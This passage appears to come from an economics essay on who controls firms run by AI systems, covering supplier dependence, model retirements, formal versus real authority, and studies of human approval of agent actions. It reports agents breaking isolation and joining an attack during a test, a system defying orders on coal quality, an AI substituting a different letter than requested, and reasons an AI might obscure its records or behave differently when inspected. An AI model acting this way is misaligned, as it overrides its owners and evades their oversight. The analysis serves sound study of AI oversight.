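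If AI systems had been doing the work of OpenAI's 770 employees, there would have been no staff letter. Microsoft could still have hired Altman and Brockman, but not most of the organisation with them. Investors could still have threatened to withhold money. The outcome would probably have depended on who could instruct the systems. The dismissal might well have stood if the directors could, but if only Altman could, they would have dismissed the one person able to run the company.

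### When nobody can replace the system

The argument's conclusion holds only if the owner can replace the AI system and the system does what the owner asks. An AI system that met neither condition would have much the same power over the owner as the indispensable mine manager has.

The boiler in the earlier example costs 40 and adds 60. This time, the power company owns the mine and the AI system that runs it. The company orders low-ash coal, but the system has a cost target and keeps sending cheaper high-ash coal, so the boiler adds only 35, less than its cost. No other system can work the mine, so if the company switched this one off, it would get none of the 60. The company foresees this and does not build the boiler, even though it owns everything involved.

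Bargaining might not rescue the company. If the system wanted something the company could grant, such as more computing power, they might agree to share the gain equally. The company would then get 30, as it did with the indispensable human manager, and still would not build. If the system did not bargain at all, the company would get only what a replacement delivered, so it would need a replacement that delivered more than 40 of the 60. With a replaceable human manager, more than 20 was enough, because the manager would settle for a share of the gain.

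Whether bargaining theory fits the relationship between AI systems and their owners depends on whether their preferences conflict. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the theory to humans and AI, and notes that there would be no conflict if AI were perfectly aligned with human preferences. It examines the hope that humans will keep bargaining power because AI will continue to need something humans supply. The same reasoning would give bargaining power to an AI system that its owner could not do without.

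Owning every copy of a system does not guarantee compliance. Imas and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in July 2026 as an example of what can happen when developers run many interacting agents without tight control. METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. The agents were acting together in a way their owner had not approved, though this is very different from staff demanding a new board of directors.

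Replacing a system may also be difficult because of the know-how stored in it. The owner can give its instructions and documents to a new system, since they are text. But Ekelhart and colleagues explain that training spreads know-how through a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and that nobody can then extract one worker's contribution. They are concerned about workers, but an owner changing systems would face a similar problem. The owner might train a successor on the old system's output, at the risk of copying its faults. However, an owner can keep an earlier version of a system, or test a new one alongside the old, far more easily than with a human manager.

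### Title and access

In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue that ownership is not the only source of power in a firm. A firm can also give people power by controlling who has access to a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a talented person. Access can motivate people better than ownership because the power it brings depends more closely on making the right investment. An apprentice working beside a master baker, for example, gains influence only by learning the craft. Ownership, by contrast, can discourage people from specialising.

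Their later paper explains why legal title may be worth little. Clients and colleagues were used to working with Saatchi and would have been less productive without him, so his talent gave him power over people the agency needed. Investors owned the shares, but no court could transfer that power to them. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have acted much earlier by deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients, instead of just setting the chairman's pay.

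In an automated firm, the critical resource might be the AI system and its accumulated records. Owners would need to know who can change the system's instructions, who can read its logs, and whether suppliers and customers rely on it too heavily for another system to replace it. A technician with the right passwords might have more power than someone with 60% of the shares. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's newest system. Without proper oversight, they could start using it to consolidate power and pursue personal objectives.

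Automation could also make legal ownership more valuable. Rajan and Zingales suggest that consulting firms may have grown because their business came to centre on a shared database of past work, which a firm can own. If AI turns more know-how into property of this kind, fewer people will be in Saatchi's position. Owners would benefit, as long as they also controlled access to that know-how.

### Who is left to refuse

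People who can refuse an owner's orders limit what the owner can do, and this sometimes benefits everyone else. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that societies often expect subordinates to question or even override illegal or unethical orders, such as a command to harm civilians. The villagers in the bakery example lost that protection once the founder could use an automated system to close their branches.

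Staff do not always use this power for the public's benefit. OpenAI's employees accused the board of undermining the company's mission, but they were also defending their own work and a chief executive they wanted to keep. Still, a decision that needs hundreds of people to cooperate has to be acceptable to more people than one that a single person with a password can carry out. Automation could therefore give owners firmer control of their firms while the firms serve fewer people's goals.

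Developers can design AI systems to refuse some orders, as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* discusses, but people disagree about which ones. Who can change the rules also matters. A rule against dismissing village staff without notice would not restrain the founder if she could delete it.

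## When the AI belongs to a supplier

The argument that automation strengthens owners assumes that the firm owns its AI system, but most firms rent one. A supplier trains the model and runs it on its own computers, and the firm pays to send it requests. The bakery family would own the ovens, the vans and the sales records, but another company would own the system that orders the flour.

### How firm and supplier divide control

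Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over a rented model. The supplier trains the model, which determines what it will readily recommend. The firm writes the standing instructions and decides where in its work to use the model. Individual users then ask questions and judge the answers. A firm can change the second and third levels but not the first. An automated firm has no individual users, so its owners control only the second level.

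The contract settles some points, such as the price and the rules of use, which the supplier normally drafts. When the contract leaves something open, each side makes the decisions about the assets it owns. The firm has the residual control right over its prompts, workflows and data, and it chooses its supplier. The supplier has the residual control right over the model's weights, so it decides how to train the model, when to update it and whether to sell the firm the next one.

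A firm can pay to have a model fine-tuned (trained further on the firm's own examples), but the result works only as long as the supplier keeps running the underlying model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice of retiring those models, and that customers' fine-tuned versions would stop working on the same day. Customers who switch from GPT-5 mini to the model OpenAI recommends will pay four times the old rate for the text they send and 2.5 times for the text the model produces.

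Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December 2026 it redirects requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps running, but the answers and the bill change. An error message would alert the bakery family, but with no staff in the firm, they might not notice that a different model had started choosing the flour.

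### How far a firm can move a supplier's model

Park's study measures how much room the supplier's training leaves. He asks a model the same question many times in neutral words and records how often it picks each option. He then adds some business context and asks again. His assumption is that training limits how far the second set of answers can move from the first. The answers within that limit are the model's "behavioural feasible set". In symbols, if p₀ is the neutral distribution of answers and p the new one, p is within reach only if

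D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and κ is the model's "deviation budget". Customers can change the model's behaviour within this budget but cannot increase the budget without access to the weights.

Suppose there are two options, and the model picks B with probability p₀, which is more than half. To reverse its recommendation, a firm has to bring that probability below one half. This requires a budget of at least

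κ = ½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀)).

The threshold is 0.51 if the model picks B 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99%, and 2.76 at 99.9%, so a strong default is much harder to overturn than a mild one.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, customers' autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, tests find contamination in food that is below the legal limit but rising. The firm can continue production and monitor the levels (option A) or halt until it finds the source (option B). In every dilemma, B fits the values that AI companies say they train for, while A serves an aim such as profit or speed. Park posed each dilemma neutrally, then under three kinds of pressure toward A: shareholders demanding cost cuts, looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A. He collected 50 one-letter answers for each version.

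He used two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public. One had learned only from a large body of text. The other had also gone through alignment training, in which developers adjust a model toward chosen values and teach it to follow instructions.

| Model | Dilemmas where B led or tied under neutral wording | Reversals under pressure |
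|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Alignment training gave Llama a default and made it hard to overturn, though the first effect is clearer. Before the training, Llama picked B 49% of the time overall, which is close to chance, so a small nudge could reverse its choice. In the dilemma about a promotion shortlist, a fall from 52% to 48% counted as a reversal. The comparison also cannot separate Llama's new values from its new ability to follow instructions, since it acquired both in the same training.

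The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty, but on third-party welfare GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku in 11%. GPT-5 mini reversed under all three pressures on whether subscriptions should renew automatically. Claude Haiku reversed only once, on whether to give long-term contractors employee status under threat of bankruptcy. A firm that wanted to keep contractors on their existing terms would have got different advice from the two suppliers.

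Park suggests that firms could use a model's answers in neutral trials to predict whether it will reverse its choice. This worked roughly as expected within the trained Llama, which reversed on two of the four dilemmas with the lowest thresholds and none of the nine with the highest. But GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku both chose B in every neutral trial, so the formula gave them the same threshold. One reversed fifteen times as often as the other. An owner would have to test a model under pressure, because its neutral answers may not reveal such differences.

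Park also asked both versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as where to cut costs. Before alignment training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The total distance from equal weights barely changed, falling from 0.32 to 0.30. Neither version was neutral, so a firm that rented either would have acquired priorities that its owners never chose. Park did not test whether instructions could change these default rankings.

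These tests have a larger gap as evidence about automated firms. Park asked the models for advice and did not tell them, in any of his three pressures, what the owner had already decided. A family that had decided to keep the ovens running would give an order, and the tests do not show whether a model would carry it out. Park deliberately kept his prompts simple to measure default behaviour, so his conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes further than his evidence. He also wrote the dilemmas himself and used small models that newer ones have overtaken. He left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the questions, so the most restrictive model he tried is missing from the results.

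Park also speculates that disagreements among managers could deepen a firm's dependence on its supplier. Managers who disagree about a choice may be glad to hand it to a system that rules out one side's option, since this spares them the argument. Firms would then delegate the decisions that the supplier's training influences most. They would also lose practice in settling such arguments themselves, which would make it harder to leave the supplier.

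### When another company controls the account

An AI agent often has to work inside accounts that other companies host. The bakery's system might log in to a flour merchant's website to place orders, and the merchant might prefer to deal with people. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder may let an agent use the account. They apply the theory of incomplete contracts to a user, a company that provides agents, and a platform that hosts the account. The right they consider is narrow, since the user can withdraw it at any time and the agent may do only what the user could already do by hand.

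Three rules could govern whether a user may send an AI agent to a platform. Under platform control, the platform can block any agent. Under user control, the user has a protected right to send one. Under certified delegation, the user has that right only for agents that meet conditions others can check, such as clear authorisation, a record for auditors, limits on traffic and minimal use of data.

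The choice of rule can determine whether the agent company invests. Suppose it can spend 22 on adapting its agent to the merchant's site, and the agent would then save the bakery 60. If the merchant can block the agent, nobody gains unless all three agree, so they split the 60 three ways. The agent company would get 20, less than the 22 it would spend, so it does not adapt the agent. If the bakery has a protected right, the merchant's consent is unnecessary, so the bakery and the agent company get 30 each and the investment goes ahead.

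But the agent might also leak other customers' data, which would cost those customers 12. The agent company could prevent this by spending 5 more, but it does not, because the loss falls on others. When certification makes access depend on that spending, the agent company still comes out 3 ahead, so it pays for both. The total gain is then 33, compared with 26 under user control and nothing under platform control.

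Zhang and Xu argue that user control does better where most of the value comes from users and agents adapting to each other, and that platform control does better where privacy, identity checks or the stability of the network matter most. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate outcomes in any real dispute.

The platform in their model is not the AI's supplier, so a firm that rents its AI may need permission from both. Certification could extend to suppliers, however. A customer that met published conditions would keep its access, and the supplier would have to show a breach before cutting it off.

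### Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with the coding tool Cursor shows how a supplier can respond when a customer changes owner. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company was withdrawing its models from Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that xAI violated the terms by training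 its models on the output of OpenAI's models. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

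The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended the access on 12 November without setting a new end date. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the more capable Astra. It also strengthens protections on the use of the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

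This can be read as hold-up, although OpenAI had little leverage because it supplied only 5% of the traffic. Cursor had built its product around OpenAI's models, among others, for nearly four years. OpenAI threatened to leave and got tighter terms. It may also have needed the deal. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing.

The contract's exit clause and the breach that Musk admitted support the view that the restraint was legitimate. But OpenAI and SpaceX also sell competing models, and a supplier that wanted to hurt a rival would have made the same announcement in August. Without the terms of the December agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether the new protections addressed a real concern or were simply a condition of continued supply. Anthropic has acted similarly. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recalls that it restricted the coding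 tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

On either reading, SpaceX bought everything Cursor owned but still needed OpenAI's consent to run the product as before. Such a clause also limits an owner's right to sell. If the bakery family's supplier distrusted a prospective buyer, the chain would be worth less to that buyer, and the family would have to accept a lower price or find another buyer.

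### Claude Fable 5

In the second case, the order came from the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5, and added safeguards to it. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security and barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

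The government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic complied but disputed how serious this was. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Anthropic called the problem relatively simple and said other public models already had the same capability.

Customers had no warning. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in an error, while new ones in Anthropic's products started on the customer's default model or an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Vercel, which routes customers' requests to several suppliers' models, suspended Fable 5 and said it did not know whether access would return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said that companies with a restricted model built into their internal tools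 or autonomous agents might need their own controls, because foreign staff or contractors could be using it indirectly.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Schenck 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). The US Department of Commerce had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to do more to detect risks, to work with the government on new releases and to report malicious activity, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, which cites Politico.

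Anthropic was not holding up its customers, since it lost the sales as well. The government's conduct toward Anthropic looks more like hold-up, because Anthropic had already spent the money to develop the model and the government obtained new commitments before allowing the model back on the market. But a government that believes a product helps attackers has an ordinary reason to stop its sale until the maker improves it. Whether this was hold-up depends largely on how dangerous the flaw was. The government's letter gave no specifics, and Anthropic, which gave the fuller public account, had a commercial interest in playing the flaw down.

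A bakery in Leeds that ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to it late on a Friday night, a few hours before the first loaves went in, because of a dispute the bakery had no part in. It could have fallen back on Opus 4.8 if someone had arranged the switch or the system could switch on its own.

### Several suppliers, open weights, or a model of one's own

Renting from several suppliers gives the firm something to fall back on, as a replacement manager did for the power company. Cursor already offered other companies' models, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor as soon as OpenAI announced its exit. This protects the firm only if it can switch suppliers. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) advises developers to keep their prompts, rules, tests and records in a form that does not depend on one supplier. A Cursor user could also buy access directly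 from OpenAI, but that would not restore the features that run through Cursor's own connection.

Having a second supplier helps an owner less when the problem is how the AI was trained. Neither of Park's commercial models would drop the cautious option on safety or honesty, so a firm that wanted different advice on those issues would have gained nothing by switching between them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so any firm can run a copy on its own machines. The developer cannot retire that copy or cut off access to it, and the firm can train it further. Without further training, the copy keeps the developer's priorities. In Park's tests, the aligned version of Llama, an open-weight model, reversed less often than GPT-5 mini.

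Open-weight models have trailed the best rented ones, but where they come from may now matter more than that gap. Two committees of the US House of Representatives judged Chinese open models close to the leading models in performance and found that the United States had no open model that could compete on price and performance, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Cursor, which had built its own coding model, Composer 2, on the Chinese Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would look into phasing such models out. The committees also proposed banning Chinese models from work under federal contracts. An American firm that switched to open weights to stop depending on its supplier might therefore face objections to the replacement from its government or its largest customer.

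The remaining option is for a firm to train and own its model, as SpaceX does with Grok. The firm then holds the residual control right over the weights, but few bakeries could afford this. The government also still has power over the model. Anthropic owned Fable 5 outright, and the June order still barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using it.

### Limits that protect other people

Supplier limits can also do some good. In Park's food example, the limit protects customers from an owner who would keep selling while contamination rises. In the bakery chain, a similar limit might replace some of the protection people lost when no staff remained to refuse an order. An owner who rents a model from a supplier with firm rules cannot simply delete those rules, as the founder could on a system she controlled.

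However, suppliers have their own reasons for setting limits, including legal liability and reputation, and the public has little say in what those limits are. A limit can also block a choice that the law allows or even requires. Park gives the example of an organisation that must by law allocate scarce medical resources on clinical criteria. Its model will not endorse the result because it was trained against discrimination. The organisation would have to accept the limit, change suppliers or stop using the AI for that decision.

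Whether supplier limits stop owners from setting a firm's goals depends partly on whether the owners know about them. Food safety law also restricts the bakery family, but the family can read the law and choose its goals within it. Park argues that customers of commercial models cannot see how the supplier has set the limits, which an update may change. He recommends that firms repeat their tests after each update and seek contractual rights over how suppliers set the limits. Without either, the family might take the system's advice as a judgement about its own business when the supplier had in effect settled the question for every customer.

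## Formal authority and real authority

A firm that trained its own model, and so needed no supplier's consent, would still have to find out what the model was doing. Its owners could have the right to decide every question but know too little to decide any of them well. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the recognised right to decide formal authority, and effective control over a decision real authority. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose, although shareholders, directors and executives all keep the right to refuse.

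Aghion and Tirole explain the gap between formal and real authority by who has the information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will let it stand if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants. An AI system that makes every operational decision would have much more information than its owners about nearly all of them.

### A model of who decides

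In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner and an agent choose among several options that look identical at first. At least one would be very bad for each of them, so neither will choose blindly. The owner's best option is worth B to her. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, she gets aB on average, where a is the congruence between them, from 0 to 1. A congruence of 0.9 may mean that she always gets 90% of B, or that the agent's favourite is the same as hers nine times in ten and worth nothing to her the tenth time.

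The owner can put effort into finding out about the options. She learns everything with probability E and nothing otherwise, at a cost g(E) that rises faster and faster. The agent learns everything with probability e. If the owner is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite and she approves, because aB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

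EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E).

Becoming informed raises what she expects from eaB to B, so each extra unit of probability is worth (1 − ea)B to her. She stops when the next unit costs as much as that:

(1 − ea)B = g′(E).

She therefore looks less often when the agent is better informed, and also when its aims are closer to hers.

Suppose B = 100 and the cost of looking is cE²/2, so the owner's best choice is E = (1 − ea)B/c. Take c = 100 and a = 0.9. If a human manager is informed half the time (e = 0.5), the owner becomes informed in 55% of cases and her net payoff is about 60. If she replaces him with an AI system that is always informed (e = 1), E falls to 0.1 and her net payoff rises by half, to 90.5. Her share of the decisions falls from 55% to 10%, and the system makes the rest. She would have got 90 by approving everything unread, so her scrutiny adds only 0.5.

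Lower congruence changes the picture, as does a higher cost of looking.

| Congruence (a) | Cost of looking (c) | Cases the owner decides | Her payoff | Payoff if she approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10% | 90.5 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 90.05 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70% | 54.5 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 7% | 32.45 | 30 |

The owner in the bottom row is right to check only 7% of cases, because checking more would cost her more than it brought in. She approves the rest unchecked and gets about a third of what she could have had. The owners with a congruence of 0.9 are also right to approve nearly everything, but they lose almost nothing by it. An observer would see much the same behaviour in both cases.

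### Too many decisions and too little time

The table covers a single decision. Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior with many subordinates whose cost depends on the total attention she gives them. With the figures in the top row, an owner facing a thousand equal decisions would spread the same total effort across all of them and have a one in ten thousand chance of becoming informed about each. Her scrutiny would still add half a unit, but to a total of 90,000. She could do better if she knew in advance which decisions mattered most, but she lacks that information too.

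Aghion and Tirole find that the best organisation always has some overload, because a boss who is too busy to interfere encourages human subordinates to take initiative. An agent whose boss often overrules him has less reason to investigate. But an always-informed system would stay informed however often its owner checked its decisions. She would also have no reason to give it formal authority, since with e = 1 she gets 90.5 by keeping that authority and 90 by giving it up.

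Urgency works against her. Suppose a proposal earns nothing until she approves it, and she has a chance h per day of getting to the bottom of it. If its effects last T days, and interest is ignored, she approves it at once whenever

a/(1 − a) ≥ hT.

Suppose the owner needs two days on average to review a decision, so h is 0.5 per day. At a congruence of 0.9, she approves unread any decision whose effects last 18 days or less. She would approve a two-week flour contract this way but would review a five-year lease. At a congruence of 0.3, she would approve unread only decisions whose effects last less than a day. But a year of two-week contracts, none of which she reviewed, can determine what kind of flour the bakeries use as firmly as one long contract would.

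### Measuring congruence

To choose E, the owner needs to know a, and she can learn a only by becoming informed about some decisions and comparing the system's choices with her own. She cannot infer it from how often she reverses the system's proposals alone. In the version of the model where the system's favourite either matches hers or is worthless to her, she reverses a proposal with probability E(1 − a). A reversal rate of 3% could therefore come from checking every decision of a system with a congruence of 0.97, a tenth of them at 0.7, or about 4% of them at 0.3. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting reversals as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that subordinates censor themselves when they expect a refusal.

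An owner in the situation shown in the bottom row who wrongly believed that congruence was 0.9 would look at 1% of cases, expect a payoff of 90 and get about 31. Looking at the wrong share of cases lowers her payoff by less than 2, since the best she could do with this system is 32.45. She loses more by not knowing that she should replace it. The accounts may not help her find out, because they would show the payoff of 31 but not the other 69, which belongs to options she never saw.

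By thoroughly investigating a random sample of a hundred decisions, the owner could usually estimate a congruence of 0.9 to within about six percentage points. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar approach, auditing a sample of the cases in which a person agreed with the machine. But a random sample will consist mostly of routine orders and may miss the one decision in ten thousand that matters. She would also learn little from it if the system behaves differently when it predicts an inspection.

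The system might not want the owner's investigation to succeed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent also decides whether to share information that makes it easier for the owner to investigate. The agent gains from sharing only if the owner's favourite project gives it more than a fraction e of the payoff from its own favourite, where e is the probability that the agent is informed. For a system that is always informed, e is 1, so it never gains from sharing. An AI system with any preferences of its own would then have a reason to keep its ledgers hard to read, unless developers had successfully trained it to report plainly, whatever the consequences for its proposals.

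An uninformed owner can still use her right to refuse. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a possible project that would harm her. If the agent can prove what it knows, she can withhold approval until it proves that its proposal is not the harmful one. The bakery family could refuse every grain contract that came without a signed delivery note from a named farm and a laboratory's test of a sample. It could do this without understanding the grain market, but evidence written by the system itself would not be enough.

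### Asking for advice or letting go

Often the agent can only make claims that the owner cannot check. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares asking such an agent for advice with letting it decide, and finds that letting it decide is better unless the conflict of interest is large.

The right number of trays to bake tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the system knows it. The family's loss is the square of the gap between the trays baked and the right number. The system always wants 10 trays too many. If the family lets it decide, the gap is always 10 and the loss is 100. If the family asks for the number and then decides for itself, it will subtract 10 from the answer, the system will add another 10 in response, and the family will soon be unable to rely on exact figures. The system can credibly tell the family only whether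 the number is above or below 30. The family then bakes 65 trays if it is above and 15 if it is below, and its loss averages about 308. Ignoring the system and baking 50 trays every day would be better than letting it decide only if it wanted more than about 29 extra trays.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the owner worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In other models, a veto helps the owner when the threat of it makes the agent drop bad proposals. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, one division of a firm takes an informed division's advice at face value, so the informed division gets its way whichever of them has formal authority.

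These results cast doubt on how much control the owner gets from her right to refuse. But they assume that she knows how far the agent's aims differ from her own. The family in the example could compare its options only because it knew about the 10 trays. If it had given up the decision permanently and later found that the system's target was 40 trays too high, it would be stuck with a loss of 1,600. It would also have lost the ability to change the firm's goals, and that ability is one of the conditions for setting them.

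In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) model a principal who can give a decision to a human agent or to an AI whose choices may be closer to what she wants. Giving it to the AI weakens the human's motive to learn about the options. When the principal needs that human effort, she is more likely to leave the person in charge, and she may even prefer a less reliable AI. An automated firm has no such agents to motivate, so this reason for keeping people in charge disappears. The owner's own effort is still at risk, because she examines the options less as the system improves.

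### How often people overrule AI

The theory predicts that people with the final say will often approve decisions without examining them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who watch and step in for exceptions, and people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall results. Approving each decision gives the most control, but as the volume grows, people start approving without scrutiny. Shareholders are at best over the loop, a role that works at any volume but reveals individual harms late.

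Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, used to ask the user's permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

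A test with dangerous commands is more informative because the right answer is always to refuse. The blog Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify replacing human approval with the classifier for most of its plans, so independent replication would be valuable.

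Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This is the best evidence here that owners could stay out of operations and still set the goals. People seem to read the plan and then approve the steps with little review. But those users are mostly programmers, who can understand a plan for a program, and some rejections may be requests for small changes.

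Rules set in advance might avoid the fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action for approval, a second left the review to an AI model, and a third set standing rules. These rules were "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

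The group with standing rules did worst, with about 60% of the unrequested actions going through, against about 40% when people approved each action and 46% under the AI reviewer. Participants in the standing-rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them one at a time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, 133 did so after a person approved them. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so Yan cannot say which feature caused the difference. The participants were also supervising errands in a simulation and had no owner's stake in the result.

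People may also carry out a different decision from the one they made. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI that was supposed to help with a cancellation letter substituted one asking for a suspension. Of the 60 participants given this version, 45 sent the substitute. Afterwards, 11 of those 45 said they wanted a cancellation, contrary to the letter they had sent. The other 34 said they wanted a suspension. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, and others may have adopted the letter's aim. The experiment cannot separate the two because participants were asked after they had sent the letter. Similarly, an owner who comes to want whatever the firm is already doing would look, from outside, like an owner whose firm follows instructions.

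Evidence from courts, by contrast, shows that people do not always defer to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who saw the recommendations of one risk assessment followed them 70% of the time, and that several other studies found frequent overriding. In one laboratory study, participants who received an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. But judges handle each case separately, have professional training and must answer for the result, and few owners of an automated firm would be in that position for each order of flour. Overruling an algorithm also does not always improve the decision. The review notes that some deviations from the recommendations may reflect racial bias, although one study found that a subset of judges did better than the algorithm.

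Occasional overruling may achieve little even when the person is always right. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates online shops in which the platform and the sellers separately learn to exploit the weaknesses of customers' AI shopping agents. When customers ignored their agent and picked the best product themselves 10% of the time, the harm fell by 9%. It fell by 20% when they did so 20% of the time, and by 59% at 50%. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, too, an owner's gain from looking is proportional to how often she looks.

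### Choosing the system's aims beforehand

An owner may not need to check an AI system's decisions often if she can choose its goals. Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as fixed, but they mention that a superior might raise it through recruitment, training, career paths and rules about what subordinates may do. An owner could go further with an AI system than with a human manager, who can hide his ambitions in an interview. She could write the system's instructions, test it on last year's decisions, and reject it before it made any purchases.

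By the table's figures, this is also where her effort would gain her the most. Starting from the bottom row, cutting the cost of looking to a tenth raises her payoff from about 32 to 54.5. Raising congruence from 0.3 to 0.9 takes it to about 90, and she can then stop looking almost entirely. If the same system runs all twelve bakeries, one careful test covers the whole chain, whereas twelve managers would each need their own. However, any fault the test missed would be in all twelve bakeries.

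An owner who replaced a human manager with an AI agent would lose the use of incentive pay. In an extension of the model of formal and real authority, a manager paid enough for good results will forgo his own preferences and always recommend what the owner wants. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. An owner who can choose the agent's aims needs incentives less, but she still needs some way to check that the agent pursues those aims. If she rents the AI model, its supplier has already made part of the choice.

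Owners can also settle in advance which decisions the system may make. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that the rules authorise. The system acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. When it is unclear whether an action falls inside, the probability required to go ahead rises with the stakes. The family might let the system reorder yeast at a 90% probability that the rules allow it, but require 99.9% for closing a branch. Much depends on who estimates this probability. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that trust should rest mainly on externally validated evidence rather than the AI's stated confidence. The envelope saves attention only if owners are willing to write rules definite enough to settle a decision, and most of Yan's participants were not.

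### Checking the checkers

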